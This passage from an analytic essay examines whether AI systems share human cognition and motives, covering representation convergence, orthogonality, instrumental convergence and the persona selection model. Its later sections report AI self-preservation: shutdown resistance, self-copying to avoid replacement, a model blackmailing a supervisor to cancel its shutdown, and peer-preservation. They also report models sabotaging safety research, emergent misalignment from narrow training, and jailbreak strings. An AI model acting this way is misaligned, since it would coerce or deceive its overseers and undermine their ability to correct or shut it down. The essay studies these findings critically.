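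One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

For example, suppose the correct word is "cot", and the model's decoding favours "cot" over "cat" by 10 to 1. If "cat" is 50 times as common in such sentences, a system that combines these odds by multiplication will favour "cat" by 5 to 1. A better decoder that favours "cot" by 1,000 to 1 will get it right, but the combined odds will be only 20 to 1, so word frequency could still cause an error on a harder example.

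OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than earlier models but, like them, was more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more text for improbable answers.

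Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions. It scored 99.9% on the rare acronyms, but used far more text to do so. On a harder sorting task that used only words beginning with "i", o1 was clearly better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

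Later tests found similar effects. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly but kept treating its answer as a possible error because it did not make sense in English. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested whether models would answer from a table altered to contradict what they had learned in training. When GPT-5.4-Mini only had to look up one entry, it did as well with the altered table as with the original. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, its accuracy was 18.92 points lower with the altered table. Stronger models did better but still showed a gap.

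These errors fit the way developers train language models, but that doesn't make them unique to models. People also tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and someone decoding a cipher by hand will notice a slip more easily if the message should make sense. To show that the models' errors differ from people's, researchers would have to give people the same ciphers and tables. A model that can write and run a short program can avoid these errors on ciphers, much as a person avoids slips in arithmetic by using a calculator.

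### Languages that no one speaks

Noam Chomsky has argued that a visiting Martian might think all humans spoke a single language with minor variations. In his view, people are born with biases that make them learn only certain kinds of language. Grammatical rules, for example, depend on how words group into phrases, and no known language forms questions by reversing the order of the words or puts a marker exactly three words after each verb. If language models also had trouble learning such "impossible" languages, they might share some of the human biases, or people might not need inborn ones.

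In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned English more easily than altered versions of it. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six kinds of alteration. They trained a new copy of GPT-2 on each version and recorded how well it predicted unseen text during training. The real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. GPT-2 favoured the real language in eight of the nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences.

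In principle, a sentence is as predictable backwards as forwards. The probability of "dogs bark" is the probability of "dogs" times the probability that "bark" follows it, which equals the probability of "bark" times the probability that "dogs" comes before it. Any difference in performance between the two directions must therefore come from the learner. GPT-2 did not consistently perform better in the human order.

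The test measures how easily a model learns to predict text, which is only one aspect of learning a language. Ziv and colleagues also trained their models somewhat differently from Kallini's group, for example in how they split text into tokens, and acknowledge that these differences could affect the results. They don't know whether larger models would behave the same way. Still, if a system can learn reversed Italian about as easily as Italian, its fluent Italian is poor evidence that it learned the language as a child does.

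### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence concerns internal representations. A network turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that have similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the two networks' lists may differ in length and order.

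Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared how vision models and language models represent 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption. The score was the share of those captions that belonged to the ten chosen images, so three matches gave 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also represented images more similarly to one another.

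Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare this model to Plato's idea of a true reality behind the shadows that people see. They expect convergence for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

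Huh and colleagues also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealised world where pictures and words both record every event completely. If cups and saucers each appear in 10% of scenes, and together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance (0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)). In the idealised world this ratio is the same in photographs and in text, so networks that learn such ratios from either source end up with the same similarities between things. In the real world, people don't mention things everyone takes for granted, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example the paper itself gives.

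The highest agreement between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models had something in common but were far from identical. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement. They cite other research in which networks' representations resembled activity in human brains, but their own score compares models only with one another.

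### Challenges to the evidence for convergence

Two studies from 2026 examine how much of this agreement is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. When representations are long lists of numbers and are compared on few examples, they look somewhat alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks give 100 chances of a lucky match, while two 80-layer networks give 6,400.

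To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each image had the wrong caption, measured how high the scores went, and counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, the trend towards convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared. The same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models, but the distances between them no longer matched.

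Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so any two models will pick it. In a larger collection, a vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

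A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the items within each category differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't explain the whole gap.

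*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another using a measure of overall similarity. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. Training had made the models less alike, so much of their similarity must have come from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated in wide networks, so neither number means much by itself. But since untrained networks can score 0.864, a high score does not prove that networks have learned the same model of the world.

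Other researchers remain convinced that models' representations are converging. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", though it reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect outputs, in addition to how similar they are. For each word, the researchers found the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly matched these directions in a text-only model to those in a model that also processes images. When they added a rotated direction to one region of an image, the second model named a different object there. This would be unlikely to work if the models shared only a high score on a flawed measure. But it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues'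 results, because naming an object requires only the right category.

### How models and people sort objects

Researchers who study object concepts often show people and models three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer, and ask which is the odd one out. From many such choices, they can work out which properties a person or a model relies on. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million choices from a language model and a model that also takes images, covering 1,854 objects. They could explain the choices with 66 dimensions, many of which had obvious meanings, such as being an animal or being food. The dimensions resembled those that other researchers had derived from human choices, and partly predicted activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

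Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on networks trained to recognise images and found less similarity to humans. People relied mainly on what objects are and what they are for, while the networks relied more on visual properties such as shape and texture. Closer tests showed that some of the networks' dimensions responded to different things than the human dimensions they had seemed to match.

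The two studies don't contradict each other, since they examined different kinds of model and measured different things. Du and colleagues inferred the models' dimensions from their answers, much as psychologists do with people, while Mahner and colleagues calculated the networks' choices from their internal activity. A chatbot is trained on many sentences in which people group cats with dogs, so it can make human-like choices even if its internal processing is quite different from a person's.

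Even studies that compare only outputs can reach different conclusions about how closely the same kind of system resembles humans. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar and Torre (2026) gave people and models a task in which they chose what evidence to collect and then made a decision. Longer reasoning made the models more human-like in how they weighed evidence and turned beliefs into choices. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), at least 25 people judged how likely each of 210 conclusions was. Reasoning models' answers varied much less than people's did.

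A model can match a group's average judgment without matching how much judgments vary within the group. If half of a group rates a conclusion 20% likely and the other half rates it 80% likely, a model that always answers 50% matches the group's average but no one in it. Comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people is slightly unfair, though, because a single person asked 25 times would also vary less than 25 different people. The mismatch is stronger evidence against using one model to represent a population than against calling the model human-like.

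### Shared data or a general law of minds

Two students who both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia probably used the same bad source, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Similarities between AI systems and people could likewise come from human data rather than from any general law about how minds represent the world. Language models learn from what people write, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take. Both kinds of data reflect what people notice and how they categorize things. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories an expected result of overlapping internet data.

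Some direct evidence suggests that data matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a small text model trained on the texts that accompany 940 million images on the web. It scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models, while a general language model over 600 times its size scored 0.154. The small model also had a different training method, so its data may not be the only reason for the closer agreement. But if size and general ability mattered most, the larger model should have scored higher.

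Developers' aims are another possible cause. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do. That goal could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

To separate these causes, researchers need a capable system that has learned nothing from people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, comes close. It learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its network nevertheless represented many human chess concepts, such as king safety and material balance. Human data can't explain this similarity. It probably arose because AlphaZero and human players face the same game, in which an exposed king is dangerous for any player.

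AlphaZero had also learned things that human players had not. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns and then studied AlphaZero's moves for them, after which all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

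The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it does show that the best human players can learn concepts that are new to them. Chess may also favour convergence more than most tasks, because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

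## Expecting human motives in machines

The rules of chess determine a chess program's goal. People forecasting the goals of a more general AI system have to guess, and they often do so by asking what they would want in its place.

Covers of early science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that an alien with a different evolutionary history would be unlikely to desire her. The artists probably never asked what an alien would find attractive. They saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, so they drew an alien that responded to it.

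The artists had mistaken a property of the observer for a property of the thing observed. A woman's attractiveness, unlike her height, depends on who is looking. "She is attractive" is short for something like "most men find her attractive", which doesn't imply that aliens would. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this mistake the mind projection fallacy, and was mainly concerned with probability. For a player who sees only the back of a card, the chance that it is the ace of spades is 1 in 52, while a dealer who has peeked at the same card is certain whether it is. People make a similar mistake about AI if they assume that a task is boring in itself, or that power is desirable in itself.

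### The human traits behind common forecasts

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI could be even less like a person than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, and a member of a social species might resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these things. Several common forecasts nevertheless depend on an AI having a particular human trait.

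| Forecast | Trait it assumes | Why the trait might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take revenge for unpaid work | Resentment | An AI may place no value on pay or fairness |
| AI will want to prove itself the best | Pride | Deep Blue won without any wish to prove itself |
| AI will tire of repetitive work | Boredom | A program can calculate digits of pi for as long as it has power |
| AI will despise human emotion | Disgust | A machine without emotions would not feel disgust either |
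| AI will grow kinder as it grows wiser | Benevolence | Skill at planning can serve unkind goals too |

Projecting human motives onto machines does not always make people more afraid, since the forecast about kindness is hopeful. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) would have other qualities that people associate with wisdom, such as humility, scientific curiosity and a lack of interest in possessions.

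Some of these traits serve a function in people that a machine may also need. Boredom, for example, gets people to drop activities that no longer teach or reward them, and a learning program may need a rule for when to try something new. Such a rule would make the program switch tasks without making it resent whoever assigned them. A system trained on human writing might also pick up the traits themselves, as the persona selection model predicts for AI assistants.

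Forecasters also need to say what they mean by "want". If Anyone Builds It defines the word by behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it persistently overcomes obstacles to reach it, whether or not it feels anything. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

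### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill to pursue any final goal.
3. Gaining more of the skill does not by itself replace the agent's final goal.
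4. So a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, including a trivial one such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, may object to the third step. They may argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover that cruelty is wrong, and that perhaps nobody can fully understand this without being moved to avoid cruelty. Bostrom first cites Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, but the thesis does not depend on this view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have another desire that overrides them, or might plan very well without ever acquiring them.

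Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning around this preference. This distinction protects the thesis partly by definition, since it counts planning as intelligence and leaves out moral insight. A moral realist could accept the definition and still expect good planners to become moral in practice. But to refute the thesis, the realist would have to show that moral understanding outweighs every competing desire in any possible mind, which is hard to believe when people often do things they think are wrong.

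A more practical objection is that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible but unlikely. Bostrom agrees that the orthogonality thesis does not make any combination easy to build. The size of the space of possible minds doesn't show which combinations are likely either. But he also predicted that an AI that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This prediction was more plausible when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand.

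The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a story of this kind in 2019, in which an AI instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the quickest way to run trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) put the plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. Thorstad argues that a system with this much moral understanding is less likely to misread a badly stated goal. However, under the orthogonality thesis, a system could understand what people value without pursuing it, and an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act.

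### The instrumental convergence argument

Bostrom's other thesis concerns what an agent will do if nobody knows its final goal. He argues that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means:

1. The agent has a final goal that it can still promote in the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals, certain things would help, including staying in operation, keeping the same goal, and gaining knowledge, technology and resources.
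3. An intelligent agent is likely to notice this.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

None of these steps involves fear, ambition or pride. Stephen Omohundro, who made a similar argument in 2008, called the resulting tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom rejects the term because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble with the authorities that would get in the way of their other aims, but we would not say they have a drive to file taxes.

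The predictions can also differ from what a person would expect. People usually value survival for its own sake, but a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy. Bostrom therefore considers keeping the same final goal more fundamental than survival for such programs. A program might accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on.

Thorstad argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI may likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Most people seek some money but very few seek to rule the world, so he adds that predictions of catastrophe need a stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power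 to permanently disempower humanity.

Other philosophers ask how much the argument predicts even for an agent with no scruples. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a choice between outcomes A and B, and the other leading only to outcome C. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the agent will tend to keep its options open, preferring the first door in two cases out of three and the second in the remaining case. If the second door instead led to a choice between C and D, both doors would offer two options, and counting them would not predict which door the agent prefers.

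In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they offer unless we know something about its goals. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence, concedes that a reason to avoid human control is "an incentive, not a prediction" if we have no measure of its strength.

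### The charge that fear of AI is anthropomorphic

Some critics think that people who fear power-seeking AI are making the same mistake as the magazine artists. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He sees no reason to expect a machine to have the desire for dominance that natural selection gave some primates. In a passage from his later book *Enlightenment Now*, printed in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he compares the popular idea of intelligence to a wish-granting potion that agents have in different amounts.

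In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce. Intelligence and dominance are less closely linked in other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

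This is a good objection to inferring a desire for power from intelligence alone. But Pinker also writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence does not give an agent its final goals, but they disagree about which means an intelligent agent would choose to pursue them.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that the idea of instrumental convergence is itself anthropomorphic. Animals have lasting goals that apply in every situation, and according to the essay, people wrongly expect the same of AI goals. A chess program tries to win, but it does not resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. Developers could give other systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and give way to new instructions.

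The chess program is a weak counterexample because its calculations include nothing outside the board, so it cannot represent a shutdown or plan to prevent one. An agent that reads emails and operates computers may be able to do both. The proposal about limited goals is more promising, though it relies on developers being able to give an agent the goals they intend.

The charge that people expect human motives in machines appeared again in April 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not work this way, and that someone fetching a cup of coffee does not first try to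 gather all the world's resources. Mitchell thinks that chatbots seem to have a survival instinct because they use language so well, and that nobody worries about a video generator trying to stay switched on.

Mitchell's coffee example counts against Hinton's claim about "any" intelligent agent, since people are intelligent agents. It does not show how an AI will behave, because people have many other concerns that limit what they will do to get coffee, and an AI might not share them. The instrumental argument does not apply to the video generator in the comparison, because a system that turns a request into a film does not make plans in the world.

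The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told *Quanta Magazine* that a system can care about its survival only if it has a body that must constantly maintain itself or fall apart. A living cell has to take in nutrients and keep its membrane intact, so some things are good or bad for it. What a language model writes, by contrast, has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents* (Jaeger, 2023) similarly argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. The *Quanta* essay concludes that self-preservation must be a system's core goal, not a subgoal.

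Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but the conclusion about subgoals does not follow. Deep Blue protected its queen because a queen is useful for winning, without caring about the queen or the win. An agent could protect its power supply in the same way.

### The reply that planning needs no emotion

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook exchange in which Russell replied to LeCun and Zador with an example. He described a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made over time, in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 5%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the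 best plan is to press it. Pressing it is still the best plan if the chance is one in a million, even though Russell put no emotions or survival instinct into the model.

LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a robot without safeguards in its objective. If harming a person subtracts 10 from the robot's reward, pressing the button is worth −9, so the robot leaves the human alone. But if the robot can instead lock the door to the room with the off switch, and its objective doesn't penalize that, locking the door is again worth 1. Developers would have to foresee every such plan or find a way for the robot to learn what people would object to.

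LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a goal with a clear end, but Bostrom had noted in 2012 that an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32, so it may keep acquiring resources to check again. It would stop if checking had even a small downside, as long as that outweighed the remaining doubt.

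By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that a machine's objective matters, and the dispute had shifted from anthropomorphism to whether people can get that objective right. LeCun observed that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as support for his own view, because the company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

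### An agent that resists interruption

Suppose an AI agent learns midway through a task that someone is about to shut it down, and it tries to prevent this. A human-like drive to survive could explain the behaviour, but so could instrumental reasoning about the task. The agent could also be imitating stories in which machines resist being shut down. Or training may have left it with a quirk, such as a habit of carrying on until a task is done, because developers rewarded finished work. Changing the situation should help tell these explanations apart, at least roughly.

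| Change to the situation | Survival drive | Instrumental reasoning | Imitation | Habit of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has already finished | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story | Stops resisting |
| A successor will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story | Still resists |
| A dry description replaces a dramatic one | Still resists | Still resists | Mostly stops | Still resists |

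An agent that reasons instrumentally should even switch itself off if that serves its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley with this consequence. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it expects a better outcome from running, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects a better outcome from that. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the off switch. Developers might avoid the problem by making an agent care about the interference itself.

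Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which models had resisted shutdown. It concluded from the written reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main task. The resistance vanished when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that it also vanished when they told three leading models that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system, which would presumably have made a person afraid of death resist harder.

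Written reasoning can be misleading, but these changes in behaviour also suggest that the models resisted mainly to do what they thought the user had asked. They may still have a weaker general tendency to keep running, which clear instructions can override.

Hinton drew a different conclusion in a July 2025 lecture. After describing a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, he said, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine countered with transcripts from the research group Apollo Research, in which researchers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. This undermines the claim that chatbots want to survive as humans do, but it supports the instrumental argument, because the chatbot treated its own survival as a means to the energy goal it had been given. By saying that nothing else mattered, the researchers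 removed the competing goals that Thorstad expects to restrain an agent, so the test is weak evidence about agents with ordinary instructions.

Imitation is a serious rival explanation for another well-known case. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Human Progress notes that every detail of the set-up pointed towards blackmail, and that colleagues in the emails spoke of the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. A model trained on human stories might have been continuing this one. If it made the same threat after reading a dry version with the same facts, imitation would be less likely.

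Training also seems to affect what models say about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human ratings. This could be a quirk of what raters rewarded, or training could have made the models better at reasoning about goals. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. The paper warns that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

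Some reported behaviour is hard to explain as self-preservation. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang describes recent findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. A reader who projects human motives onto the models will see this as loyalty. The models may instead have imitated loyalty from human writing, or judged the other model useful for their task. Researchers could test the second explanation by making the other model plainly useless for the task.

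The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions should help if a model has misunderstood its priorities, but they may not restrain an agent whose goals conflict with them. Changing the training data might reduce imitation without affecting an agent's ability to work out for itself that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. The harm can be the same whatever the cause. Mitchell acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

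## Whether human psychology predicts AI trained on human writing

The main modern argument for reasoning about AI in human terms is that if an AI system behaves as though it were playing a role, people may be able to predict it by asking what the character would do. This argument relies on the fact that developers train language models on human writing, which is full of characters, whereas the magazine artists assumed that any mind would want what theirs did.

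### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, gave the argument its current name in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit earlier writers with the idea. They consider whether to picture an AI assistant as a rigid program that matches patterns, an inscrutable alien, or something like a digital human. They describe assistants such as Claude as "shockingly human-like", even though the digital human seems the least likely of the three, because neural networks differ greatly from brains and their training is nothing like a childhood.

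Marks and colleagues start their explanation with pre-training. A network that predicts text has to predict what the people in the text will do. In one example, a version of Claude that had only been pre-trained continued a story in which Linda asks David, a former coworker, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. In the network's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network had to keep track of what each character knew and wanted. Marks and colleagues call any character a network can simulate a persona, whether it is a real person, a fictional one or a robot.

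A developer can make a crude assistant from such a network without further training by giving it the start of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The network generates the Assistant's next reply, as it would for any other character. Post-training makes helpful and accurate replies more likely. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines the Assistant's character, but the network is still generating a character's replies, and that character's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

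This is why Marks and colleagues would anthropomorphise the character but not the network. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of their work, points out that it makes sense to discuss Hamlet's psychology even though he isn't real. A reader can predict what Hamlet will do from his wish for revenge without thinking that the book wants anything. Similarly, someone who knows that the character Claude prefers not to help with dangerous requests can predict that it will object to being retrained to help with them.

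The character need not resemble an ordinary person, because people also write about machines. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to imply that it had a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal. Someone might have guessed paperclips by considering what people write about AIs with secret goals, but not by asking "What would I secretly want?" The persona selection model therefore supports predicting an assistant's behavior from human writing, and from one's own wishes only where both give the same prediction.

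### Training examples as evidence about a character

Some of the best evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly wide effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although the training had mentioned neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Similarly, when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also sabotaged safety research.

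Marks and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that training on a particular answer to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. The invented figures below use Bayes' rule to show how this could work. The network's predictions at first strongly favour a helpful Assistant, and it is then trained on one example in which the Assistant writes insecure code that nobody asked for.

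| Character | Weight before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 97% | 1% | 38% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 40% | 31% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 80% | 31% |

A second such example would raise the malicious programmer's weight to 66%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the example would be no evidence of which character was answering. The weights would stay at 97%, 2% and 1%.

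Experiments have produced the same contrast. When researchers kept the insecure code but reworded the requests to ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to children, who learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying, but learn to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. The code was essentially the same both times, so it can't explain the difference on its own. A simpler explanation than a change of character is that the model may have learned only to write insecure code on request, which wouldn't require its other behavior to change.

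In another result, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Explaining this doesn't seem to require that the model simulate anyone. Old bird names mostly appear in old documents, so a network that continues a document in the same style would make this mistake.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by changing which characters appeared in the pre-training text. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Statements about an assistant can also shape its behavior without any demonstration. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German," but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told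 the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

### Shared internal representations

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network uses the same machinery for the Assistant as for characters in stories, so researchers have also examined networks' internal activity. In 2025 Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training, and found features (patterns of internal activity) that had become more active. The one they called the "toxic persona" feature had the most control over the bad behaviour. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training text.

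Lu and colleagues found a direction in language models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful kinds of people. There would be no particular reason to expect this overlap if post-training had built the Assistant from scratch.

These findings may overstate the case for the persona selection model. Features that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it develops later, in which case researchers would mostly find features that support the model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as the streetlight effect. Researchers have found some features that exist only after post-training, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were new in this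 way, but counting features doesn't measure their influence, and a single new feature that controls refusals could matter more than thousands of old ones.

### Mistakes a person would not make

Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. People rarely behave in these ways, so these behaviors seem to count against the persona selection model.

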